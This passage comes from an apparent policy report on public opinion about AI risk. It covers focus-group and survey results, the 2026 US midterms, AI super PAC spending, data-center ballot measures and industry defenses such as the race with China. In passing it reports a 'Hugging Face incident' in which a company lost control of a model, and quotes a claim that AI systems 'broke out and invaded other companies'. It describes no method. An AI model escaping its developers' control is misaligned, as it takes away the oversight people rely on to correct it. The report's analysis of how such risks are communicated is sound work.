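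Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" on both conservatives and liberals. Participants brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*, partly because the new script admitted that the subject sounded like science fiction.

Other polling helps explain why the executives weren't very persuasive. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Politico's poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction sincerely believe it, but 26 percent thought they were marketing their products. An event like the hack can also convince people who distrust the executives, because they don't have to take the executives' word for it.

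The focus groups are weak evidence of how large the effect was. Engagious names neither its sponsor nor the number of participants. Different groups heard the two scripts, and the August script also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which worked better. The earlier claim had failed because users did not think it applied to them. The news had also changed in the meantime. A fair test would have randomly assigned people to hear about either the executives or the hack in the same week.

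The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that a company can lose control of a model, but it killed nobody and does not show that superintelligence would kill everyone. It also shifts the accusation toward one firm's conduct, so a listener could conclude that OpenAI should run its tests more carefully, which is much less than people who make the charge of imposed risk want.

Engagious found that, even in July, participants backed six specific measures whether or not they worried about a catastrophe in the distant future. The firm's proposals included government testing for risks, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred particular measures to the general idea of more regulation. Some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce the rules, and one woman asked who was regulating the regulators. Some conservative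 men objected that nothing would bind China, but most of them supported a binding international agreement.

The order of topics may matter too. Engagious recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moving on to Hugging Face, and only then raising catastrophe. The themes that won Seismic's test would thus come before the one that lost. The idea is sensible, but the firm did not report testing another order, so the benefit of this one is a guess.

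### Naming somebody

British research suggests that an accusation works better when it is directed at someone. *What the UK public thinks about AI*, a study by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, combines focus groups with survey data that YouGov collected from 2,911 adults in December 2025. Sixty-nine percent were concerned about AI's future and 19 percent excited. The researchers also had people rate how persuasive they found five policy messages from moment to moment, on a scale from 0 to 100.

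The best messages named a specific actor, a concrete consequence and a clear remedy. These are three of the four parts of a moral frame, and the fourth, a victim, is easy to infer from the consequence. Messages that offered hope without a responsible actor or a plan did well while people were listening but "collapsed on reflection" and divided listeners along party lines. A dial test that records only first reactions could therefore mislead a campaigner.

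Calling for regulation to rein in billionaires' power over technology was the only frame in the study that united supporters of the left-wing Greens and the right-wing Reform UK. Sixty-eight percent of the whole sample thought AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations. In the focus groups, participants returned to this idea unprompted. "It's for those people up there, it's not for us," said Diane, a former teacher in Lancashire.

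British participants also distinguished between what they feared and what they expected. They were very worried about AI's role in biological weapons and the control of nuclear weapons, but thought these dangers remote. They found the loss of privacy and of low-paid jobs both worrying and likely. The difference resembles the American gap between being concerned about extinction and thinking it likely.

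The largest body of American message research concerns a different charge, that AI is biased. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes work with 8,255 people, of whom 7,867 took part in three survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. The institute, which studies how to communicate about social issues, randomly assigned the experiments' participants to read one of several short messages about bias or none, then asked about their understanding of AI and their support for policies to prevent harm. One message compared AI to a rigged game, and another compared it to an amplifier that turns up society's prejudices.

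FrameWorks' design measures persuasion much better than a forced ranking does, because it includes a control group who read no message, and their answers show what opinion would have been without one. But the experiments were about bias, and they ended two months before Altman, Amodei and others signed their statement on extinction, so the results would not transfer easily to the charge that AI developers are risking everyone's life.

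A smaller finding from the same project bears more directly on blame. FrameWorks gave 250 people one of five definitions of AI as a computer process for finding patterns in data. The two most effective definitions made people less inclined to describe AI as sentient or conscious. Gray and colleagues found that people who see harm look for a mind that intended it. If a machine does not seem to have a mind, they may blame the company that built it. FrameWorks did not test whether they do, and describing AI this way has a drawback for campaigners because it also makes AI sound less likely to take over the world.

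### Does the missing consent matter?

None of this research shows what the words "without our consent" add to a warning. Consent was not among Seismic's six themes or the main topics of Engagious's script, and FrameWorks tested messages about bias instead. The British frame about billionaires comes closest because it concerns who holds power, but people can resent billionaires without objecting to a danger nobody agreed to.

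There is some reason to expect that describing a risk as imposed would help persuade people. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people in their earlier five-country survey saw technological change as something that happens to them, and that this added to their sense of grievance. The British researchers describe a public overtaken by a technology "it did not ask for". But Slovic found that whether people chose a risk was only one of many things that affect how they feel about it. People who have been warned that everyone might die might not feel much worse about the risk on hearing that they had no say in it.

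An experiment could separate the two. All the participants except a comparison group would read the same paragraph, which would explain that companies are trying to build superintelligence and that some of their own researchers think it could kill everyone. Only the last sentence would differ:

- The neutral version would end with a fact of similar length, such as where the companies have their offices.
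- The consent version would add that nobody has asked the public whether to take this risk.
- The decision version would add that a few executives will decide whether to take it.

The comparison group would read nothing. Everyone would then say how dangerous they think AI is, how much they blame the companies and which issues matter most to them. To measure action, the researchers would offer a link to write to a member of Congress and count how many people sent a message. They would ask the questions again two weeks later, because first reactions can fade.

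The study would have to be large. For four chances in five of detecting a difference at the usual 5 percent level of significance, a common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average share of people who give a certain answer and d is the difference between the groups. Detecting a rise from 50 to 55 percent in the share who blame the companies would take about 1,600 people per group. If the sentence raised the share who write to Congress from 3 to 4 percent, detecting the change would take about 5,400 people per group. Four groups of that size would total more than 21,000 people, about 20 times as many as Seismic surveyed. Testing conservatives and liberals separately would double that total.

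The most informative comparison would be between the neutral version and the consent version. If people who read the consent version blamed the companies more but thought AI no more dangerous, the sentence about consent would be working as a moral accusation. If they also thought AI more dangerous, that sentence might only have made the paragraph more frightening.

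## Who is receptive: the populist right, the progressive left and everyone else

In American politics, populist conservatives and progressives accuse AI companies most loudly. They blame the same small group of very rich people, but they object to different things and want different remedies. In the midterm elections of November 2026, candidates attacked the technology industry in well over a hundred races, and voters rejected data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Most of this anger was about electricity bills and corruption. It is much less clear whether the same voters accept the charge that AI companies impose risk on others.

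### The populist right

Populist conservatives object first to elite power. "The American citizens are not gonna be supplicants to the oligarchs anymore," Steve Bannon said in September 2026 (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*).

Much of conservatives' distrust of technology companies dates from disputes over social media. Many believe the platforms silenced them, above all when Facebook and Twitter suspended Donald Trump in January 2021. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 93 percent of Republicans and 74 percent of Democrats thought social media sites probably censored political views on purpose, and 84 percent of Republicans and 74 percent of Democrats said the companies had too much political power. A company whose chatbot answers millions of people's questions could favor one side less noticeably than a platform that deletes posts.

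Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri thinks the same companies are repeating their methods in Washington. "They're replaying what they did with social media," he told Quartz around the end of 2025, after technology companies had spent $50 million on federal lobbying in nine months.

Hawley also speaks for the family and workers. He co-sponsored the bill to ban companion chatbots for minors, and in September 2025 he told a conference of national conservatives that AI threatened working people. He added that Americanism could not coexist with transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome human limits.

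Representative Chip Roy of Texas expressed the religious objection by saying, "God gave us dominion over this planet." Someone who believes this has a reason to oppose superintelligence even if it poses no risk of extinction or other harm, because it would take over a role that God gave to people.

Others on the right describe AI in terms of immigration. In *AI loses a Dallas debate*, Smith (2026) quotes Joe Allen, a contributor to Bannon's show, who told a hard-right audience that data centers were incubators for "algorithmic immigrants". "They've already broken out and invaded other companies," Allen said, apparently referring to the summer's hacking incidents. As Benford and Snow would predict, he fitted a new danger into a story his audience already knew. The comparison might not persuade a wider audience, because it insults immigrants.

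### The progressive left

Progressives focus first on who owns AI companies. In January 2025 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission, then led by the progressive Lina Khan, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff warned that such partnerships could tie AI developers to their backers and make it harder for rivals to get computing power and skilled engineers.

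Senator Bernie Sanders also warns that AI threatens workers. In October 2025, his committee staff published an estimate that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. The staff had asked ChatGPT to judge which jobs were at risk, so the number is a weak forecast. That December, Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centers.

Environmentalists are also receptive because they object to the water and electricity that data centers use. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026), an article on the left-wing site The Intercept, presented the midterms as a revolt against "tech oligarchs" and their "water-sucking, heat-spewing data centers".

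Progressives also object to billionaires' political money. Sanders has challenged AI executives to stop funding super PACs that oppose candidates who want "serious guardrails on AI". A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not donate to candidates. In These Times' *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms* (2026) argues that technology companies and their executives spent hundreds of millions of dollars on both parties and mostly lost.

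Breaking up AI companies, taxing them or giving workers a share of the gains would address much of the progressive case against them. None of these measures would make superintelligence safe, and a publicly owned laboratory could also lose control of a model. Sanders has gone further than most progressives by proposing to ban superintelligence outright.

### Sanders and Bannon share a stage

On September 15, 2026, a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Sanders and Bannon both spoke at the "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the statement against superintelligence, hosted the event. World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) lists the other speakers, including Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal and the head of the AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation. Amy Kremer, who helped organize Trump's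 rally on January 6, 2021, also took part.

Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was "as American as apple pie". He and Bannon agreed that technology companies had too much power and that people needed more control over AI. The setting was also unusual because chief executives of AI companies were calling for a slowdown while President Trump wanted to speed up, as CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* (2026) points out.

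Sanders and Bannon disagreed most sharply about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted first to "quarantine" the American AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party, which would get no chips and no access to American technology, and then to turn to regulation at home. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (Javaid and Huo, 2026) describes the two men's proposals as "far apart".

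In Benford and Snow's terms, the two men share a diagnosis but not a plan. An alliance like this can block a bill more easily than write one, because blocking doesn't require its members to agree on an alternative. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. Blackburn, a conservative Republican, led the effort, and every Democrat joined her.

The organizers' next steps suited such an alliance. They announced a coalition of more than 50 organizations that from January would concentrate on state legislatures, where the allies would not need to agree on American policy toward China. They also planned a national walkout for October 20, while Kremer's group, Humans First, ran a 35-stop bus tour called "Data Center Revolt".

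### Critics of the alliance

The World Socialist Web Site, a Trotskyist publication, accused Sanders and the union leaders of making the "fascist right" respectable. It also attacked the funding of the host, the Future of Life Institute. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave it about $665 million in cryptocurrency in 2021. In 2022 the institute offered $100,000 to a foundation linked to a far-right Swedish news outlet, but withdrew the offer before paying anything.

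The complaint about money is fair, because speakers denounced oligarchs at an event whose host owed its wealth to two of them. But Buterin's money doesn't make the warnings about AI false. The complaint about respectability is harder to judge. Sanders did give Bannon a mainstream platform, and whether that was worth it depends partly on whether the alliance gets any laws passed.

Some researchers on the left have a different objection. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that talk of hypothetical catastrophes distracted people from harm companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking data. The midterms raised the opposite possibility, that complaints about bills and corruption would distract people from the danger to humanity.

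### What the super PACs got for their money

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the politics of AI, counts $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs as of November 6. Groups that wanted stronger rules spent $44.4 million, and groups close to those in the industry who oppose regulation spent $27.9 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

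The table follows Gage's account of the main networks.

| Network | Main known donors | Aim | General election record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | One federal law that overrides state AI laws | Lost all three competitive races it chose; won mostly safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic | Binding safety rules for frontier AI companies | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
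| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Make AI money a political liability | Every candidate they opposed lost |

The networks spent most heavily in the primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis in The Intercept, described super PACs changing tactics after a backlash from both parties. Only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes the analysis.

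The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Fortune (2026) put the two sides' spending at $27 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters did not have to choose between a candidate who worried about AI and one who didn't. Fortune quotes Lasher telling both AI companies in his victory speech, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

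In the general election, Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The two groups that set out to punish the industry's allies claimed 11 wins in 11 attempts, but that total counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him. Gold (2026) reported in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* that Tomorrow Together put $2.5 million into advertisements against Husted and Roger Marshall of Kansas. Nine of the ten candidates the groups opposed were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat. A Democratic wave cannot explain his defeat, but he is only one case,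 and he could have lost for local reasons.

Public First is a better comparison because it backed candidates from both parties in the name of AI safety. The Democrats it backed won and the Republicans mostly lost, which suggests that party mattered far more than a candidate's position on AI. Win rates can also mislead when they include many races that the candidate was expected to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows that a cryptocurrency network claimed success in 92 percent of its races. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

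### Data centers on the ballot

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers. Most of the measures proposed bans, temporary halts or tighter zoning, and almost 20 were in Ohio. Gage and Stan both report that the industry lost 40 of the 41, winning only in Harwood, North Dakota. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counts two industry wins.

The same mood appeared in larger races. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers won governorships that Republicans had long held in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of voters opposed building a data center in their community.

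In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Only 3 percent had named AI data centers as the country's most important issue in NBC's October poll, but that question allowed only one answer. The exit poll asked about AI and data centers together, so a voter angry about her electricity bill and one afraid of extinction could have given the same answer.

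Newsweek had scored members of Congress from 1 for an AI skeptic to 5 for an AI booster, and its *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of 15 defeated House Republicans were boosters. But it gave no comparable figure for Republicans who kept their seats, so we can't tell whether boosters were more likely to lose than other House Republicans.

*Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters preferred Democrats on every issue except immigration. This makes it hard to interpret a poll for the advocacy group Climate Power, in which battleground voters favored Democrats on data centers by 21 points (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). Voters who had already decided to support Democrats may have preferred them on data centers for that reason.

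The local measures are stronger evidence than the candidates' results because voters decided on data centers directly, and the industry lost in places that otherwise vote very differently from one another. But the measures can't show what the rest of the country wants, since people who had already organized against a data center probably put many of them on the ballot.

### What the advertisements were about

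For *The AI Election* (2026), the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, counted political advertisements. It found what it calls "tech accountability" messages in 136 races: 100 for the House, 19 for governor and 17 for the Senate. That is roughly a quarter of all races for those offices. Democrats used such messages in 125 races and Republicans in 28. By the group's count, Democrats and their allies had run only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024.

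To find the ads, the researchers searched the closed captions of television and radio broadcasts for terms such as "data center", "big tech", "tech giant", "surveillance", "online safety" and "kids online" near a "paid for by" disclaimer. They read each match and also looked through Meta's and Google's public political ad libraries. The search covered July 1 to October 30, 2026.

The true number of races is probably higher, because the researchers had no access to streaming television and their monitoring service did not cover every station. But a race counted if it had even one advertisement, so the total is a poor measure of how often voters heard the message. Spending estimates differ widely. Tech Oversight cites about $60 million for advertisements on technology and AI, while Newsweek reports that Democratic campaigns and allied groups spent $140 million on advertising against data centers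 alone.

Tech Oversight found that candidates most often tied technology companies and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. In Alaska, for instance, the Democratic Senate candidate Mary Peltola blamed Big Tech's data centers for rising bills. Tech Oversight treated promises to protect children and warnings about AI's dangers as less common themes.

The search terms included neither "AI" nor "superintelligence", so the search could easily have missed advertisements about superintelligence. It might not have found an advertisement in which a candidate warned that AI might kill everyone but didn't mention Big Tech or a data center. The count therefore shows that campaigns often attacked the industry over money, but not exactly how rarely they raised the danger to humanity.

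Tech Oversight argues that so many campaigns would not have bought these ads unless their own research had shown the message worked. That is plausible, but Reason cites reports that operatives from both parties thought attacks on data centers were performing poorly. It also cites an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centers in their ads did worse than those who did not. That comparison is flawed because the Democrats who used the message tended to face harder contests. Tech Oversight found such messages in 86 percent of toss-up Senate races.

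### Does anger at Big Tech extend to superintelligence?

There are good reasons to expect some of the hostility toward technology companies and billionaires to carry over to AI. A voter who already thinks technology executives are greedy will be less inclined to trust their promises about safety. Gray and Wegner also found that people who see somebody as a wrongdoer tend to keep that view. Hawley, Blumenthal and Blackburn all took on social media companies before they took on AI companies, and Sanders moved from attacking billionaires to proposing a ban on superintelligence. In Britain, limiting billionaires' power over technology was the theme that united voters on the left and right.

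However, politicians have professional reasons to connect these subjects, while voters may not connect them at all. Someone may be satisfied if the data center she voted to keep out of her town goes to the next county, or, if her worry is her electricity bill, if the company pays for its own power. Shortly before the election, congressional Republicans responded to the concern about electricity bills with legislation to stop utilities from charging households for grid upgrades that data centers need. It failed to pass, but even if it had become law, it would not have restricted AI development.

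Distrust can also lead people to dismiss the warning, as with the roughly one in four Americans who think executives' talk of extinction is marketing.

Some politicians may not mean what they say, either. Sludge's *How Lutnick Gave Nvidia’s CEO a Direct Line to Trump* describes a Democratic group whose campaign strategy treats data center developers as a "reviled villain" while the developers' executives and investors help fund the group. A party that depends on the industry's money can attack it during a campaign and still do little against it after the election.

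Opposition to data centers could still restrain frontier AI without changing anyone's mind about superintelligence, because companies need enormous computing power to train their models. If enough places refused to host data centers, training would become slower and more expensive. Forty local measures are far from enough, and companies can build elsewhere, including abroad.

Anger at the industry has probably made politicians more willing to regulate AI, but nobody has shown that it makes voters more afraid for humanity. The closest thing to direct evidence is The Argument's poll, which found little relationship between expecting extinction and ranking AI as a top issue.

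### Harder audiences

Republicans loyal to Trump have a reason to resist attacks on the industry, because he has made its growth part of his economic program. In August 2026 he wrote that communities should refuse data centers only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor". In Newsweek's scores, congressional Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97. The parties' averages on AI safety were close, though, so this loyalty has not yet made safety a partisan issue in Congress.

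Many Republican voters still worry about AI. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that half of Republicans were more concerned than excited about it, almost the same share as among Democrats. The parties differed more on regulation, with 54 percent of Republicans trusting the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 percent of Democrats. A Republican can therefore share the fear and still trust the government to deal with it. This trust may depend on who is president, and if so, the two parties' answers would reverse under a Democrat.

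Business conservatives reject more of the accusation. They expect AI to make the country richer, and they argue that regulation protects established companies from new competitors. One of them is the investor and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, who was Allen's opponent in Dallas. The group Alliance for a Better Future spent about $2 million supporting three Republican Senate candidates, all of whom lost. Libertarians make a similar case from outside the party. Reason magazine calls the hostility to data centers a "moral panic" and says Trump is right about their benefits.

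People who use AI a lot, or who expect to gain from it, are likely to be another difficult audience. Slovic and his colleagues found that people who see large benefits in a technology tend to judge its risks to be small. A consultant who owns technology shares and saves an hour a day with a chatbot has two reasons to think well of the chatbot's maker. In a November 2025 poll by the public relations firm Edelman, people on low incomes were more likely than richer people to expect AI to leave them behind. But heavy use does not always reassure people, since many of Anthropic's researchers, who use AI as much as almost anyone, are frightened of what it may become.

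### Europe and Asia

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, 50 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, as were 50 percent of Italians. In the typical country the figure was 34 percent, and in South Korea it was 16 percent.

Other surveys also show more enthusiasm for AI in much of Asia than in the West. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of people in China and 80 percent in Indonesia thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. The share was 39 percent in the United States and 36 percent in the Netherlands. Edelman found that 87 percent of people in China trusted AI, compared with 39 percent in Germany, 36 percent in Britain and 32 percent in the United States. Chinese respondents may hesitate to criticize a technology that their government promotes.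 Online surveys in China also reach mostly richer, urban people.

Good data on trust in AI companies themselves are scarcer. In the Ipsos survey, 47 percent of people across 32 countries trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. The question covers only one kind of trust and applies to any business that uses AI, not just the few that build frontier models.

None of these surveys asked whether AI companies were wrongly exposing people to danger. Pew did ask whether people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. Eighty-nine percent of Indians did, compared with 44 percent of Americans and 22 percent of Greeks. People who trust their government to regulate AI may feel that somebody has already consented to the risk on their behalf. Most of them would be mistaken, because the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond the reach of most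 other governments.

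## Industry defenses: personal responsibility, energy access and the race with China

Companies facing a serious accusation usually deny it and also argue that customers chose the product, that the world cannot do without it, or that someone worse would gain if it disappeared. Frontier AI companies and their allies have used versions of all three arguments. In September 2026 President Trump took up another defense, that the danger is a hoax.

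### Blaming the customer

Tobacco companies spent decades telling juries that smokers knew the risk and took it. The strongest version of this argument rests on respect for adults' choices. People climb mountains, box and ride motorcycles, and many would resent an official who stopped them. A seller who tells the truth about a dangerous product arguably does no wrong by selling it to a willing adult. This is a defense against a charge of causing harm but not against a charge of deceit, and it fails when the customer is a child.

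Oil companies shifted responsibility less openly. In 2021 Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes used software to compare 180 ExxonMobil documents about climate change, including internal papers, scientific articles and paid opinion pieces in *The New York Times*. The internal and scientific documents tended to trace emissions to burning fossil fuels, while the newspaper pieces dwelt on consumers' demand for energy, presenting the company as merely meeting a need. Supran and Oreskes thought tobacco companies had shifted blame in the same way. The demand for energy was real, however, and although anyone can repeat their word counts, deciding what the company meant by its wording takes judgment.

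BP made the "carbon footprint" famous in the mid-2000s with advertisements and an online calculator. A footprint adds up the emissions from one person's driving, heating, flights and shopping. It can be useful, because it shows that a long flight causes far more emissions than a light bulb. But it also includes emissions that result from decisions the person never made. Two tenants with identical habits will have very different footprints if one lives in a city that gets its electricity from coal and the other in a city that uses hydropower.

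AI companies make this argument when they blame a user for misusing a product, as OpenAI did in its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit. Voters do not seem to accept it. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) asked voters when AI companies should face major fines or penalties. Seventy percent supported them if an AI gave instructions to a terrorist, a clear case of misuse, but only 43 percent did if an AI gave a student incorrect study help. The survey's publisher, the Institute for Family Studies, has campaigned against efforts to block state AI laws, but the gap between the two answers suggests that respondents did not want to punish AI companies for everything.

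Personal choice does not justify a risk to people who don't use the product. In 1978 the pollster Roper warned the tobacco industry's lobbying organization that what smokers did to themselves might be their own business, but "what the smoker does to the non-smoker is quite a different matter". In 1986 the US surgeon general concluded that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer in healthy nonsmokers, and the case for smoke-free workplaces no longer depended on protecting smokers from themselves.

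Superintelligence exposes everyone to a danger that other people create, as smoking does to nonsmokers in the same room, but nobody can leave to avoid it. Even if paying customers share the blame, that only means more people are endangering everyone else.

### Electricity for the poor

The American writer Alex Epstein offered a bolder defense in *The Moral Case for Fossil Fuels* (2014). He thinks people should judge a fuel by how much it helps them flourish, not by how much it changes nature. Cheap, reliable energy runs hospitals, tractors and water pumps. Fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and Epstein doubts that anything else could soon replace them at that scale. He concludes that restricting them would shorten lives, above all in poor countries. He adds that deaths from storms, droughts and floods have fallen steeply over the past century while fossil fuel use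 soared, and he credits the machines that protect people from the weather.

The need he describes is real. About 666 million people had no electricity in 2023, roughly 85 percent of them in sub-Saharan Africa, according to a 2025 report by the World Bank, the International Energy Agency and other bodies. About 2.1 billion people cooked with wood, charcoal or other dirty fuels, whose smoke kills many of them. Switching to bottled gas, which is a fossil fuel, would save some of their lives.

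But a rough calculation shows how little of the world's emissions this need can justify. Suppose each of the 666 million received 500 kilowatt-hours a year, enough for lights, a phone, a fan and a share of a refrigerator. Suppose too that all of it came from coal, which releases about a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour:

666,000,000 × 500 kWh × 1 kg/kWh = 333 billion kg, or about 0.33 gigatons

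The world's energy system emits about 37 gigatons a year, so this would add less than 1 percent. Epstein could fairly answer that flourishing, as he means it, takes more electricity than a few light bulbs use. At 5,000 kilowatt-hours each, enough to support some industry, the addition would be ten times larger, about 9 percent. Billions of others who have electricity but use little of it would want the same. So development does conflict with protecting the climate, although solar power, now often the cheapest new source of electricity, has made the conflict less severe than it was in 2014.

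The energy access defense also doesn't justify emissions in rich countries. A clinic in Malawi may need a generator, but that is no reason to drive a large car in Texas, and the needs of the poor are a reason for rich countries to cut first. Fuel is also not the only reason disaster deaths have fallen. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. Later storms have killed far fewer, largely because the country built shelters and a warning system, while still using little energy by rich countries' standards. And however much good oil does, that would not excuse a company for misleading people about the harm.

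### Cures and abundance

AI companies promise benefits on an even larger scale, including cures for disease and enough wealth for everyone. Like Epstein's case, this promise weighs a danger against longer and better lives. But electricity already runs hospitals, while the greatest benefits of superintelligence are still predictions, and people have to trust forecasters who are usually selling the product.

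In focus groups that Engagious held in the summer of 2026, participants heard a "techno-optimistic" script as well as the arguments for safety rules. They did not believe many of the script's claims about rapidly improving health, longevity, food production and the economy. They doubted that AI would solve the problem of its own energy use, and they rejected the idea of AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. But Engagious wanted a persuasive case for regulation, so it had little reason to make the opposing script as persuasive as possible.

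Voters seem to prefer milder promises about AI, such as help for scientists, to talk of a mission for civilization. Toscano and Stone showed voters statements by public figures without naming the speakers. Sam Altman's statement about faster scientific progress and a better quality of life won 38 percent agreement and 18 percent disagreement. The investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a "moral obligation" divided voters almost evenly, at 32 to 31 percent. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must cultivate moral discernment.

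Hearing about AI's possible benefits can also weaken support for regulation. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans, some of whom read about ways AI could help the environment. These messages made them more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more willing to subsidize AI. The experiment did not test claims about medicine or extinction, but it shows that a believable benefit can work as a defense.

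Even a cure for cancer would not show that its maker should be exempt from oversight. Drug companies cure diseases too, and regulators still make them test a drug before selling it.

### The race with China

The argument that slowing down would help China is the most important defense of frontier AI, because it addresses the charge of imposed risk. If the United States stopped and China did not, Americans would still face the danger from superintelligence but would have less influence over how it was built. If China's system worked, they might live under a rival's power. On this view, a company that keeps going isn't adding to the risk, because somebody else would impose it anyway.

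Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more careful version of the argument in June 2024. He wanted the United States to build a large lead so that it could use part of that lead for safety when the work became most dangerous. A country two years ahead of its rival could pause for six months and stay ahead, which would be impossible with a lead of only a month.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument to 2017, when the Chinese government announced its aim to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, according to a *New Yorker* report that the article cites, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. One official later concluded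 that the claim about China "was just being used as a sales pitch".

Companies soon cited competition with China to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen's firm claimed that SB 1047, California's safety bill, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's proposals for the White House's 2025 AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in a request for looser copyright rules. The super PAC Leading the Future opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Politicians also adopted the theme. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, describes how industry witnesses linked unregulated AI to American values and several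 senators then repeated the link.

The idea of a race with China cannot settle much policy by itself, because it has been used to argue both for withholding chips and for selling them. Joe Biden and Donald Trump both accepted the idea but drew different policies from it. Biden's administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by declaring a race for "global dominance" and calls for removing regulations. CFR's *The Coming AI Backlash* notes that the White House's policy framework of March 2026 focused on overriding state rules. Among companies, Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip sales to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world.

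It is also unclear whether China is in the same race. Transformer points out that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and aims instead to spread useful AI through industry and raise economic growth. China's five-year plan, released in March 2026, promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI, and the government has not pooled the country's computing power for a single effort. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds that China is not obviously trying to build superintelligence first, at least in public.

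These two sources are less independent than they look. Both rely on the work of the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the study behind the Transformer article, and Transformer's main funder also funds work on catastrophic risk. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and a government could hide a program. Still, anyone who wants to accept a risk to all humanity because of China's plans should have better evidence of those plans than this.

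Even a real race would not justify everything companies do in its name. A superintelligence that nobody could control would threaten the country that built it as much as its rivals, so coming first may bring no benefit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also argues that racing takes time and money from safety research, makes cooperation harder and could push China into a race it had not joined. Aschenbrenner's plan works only if the leader slows down when it matters, and a government that treats any slowdown as surrender is unlikely to do that.

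### Does the race change minds?

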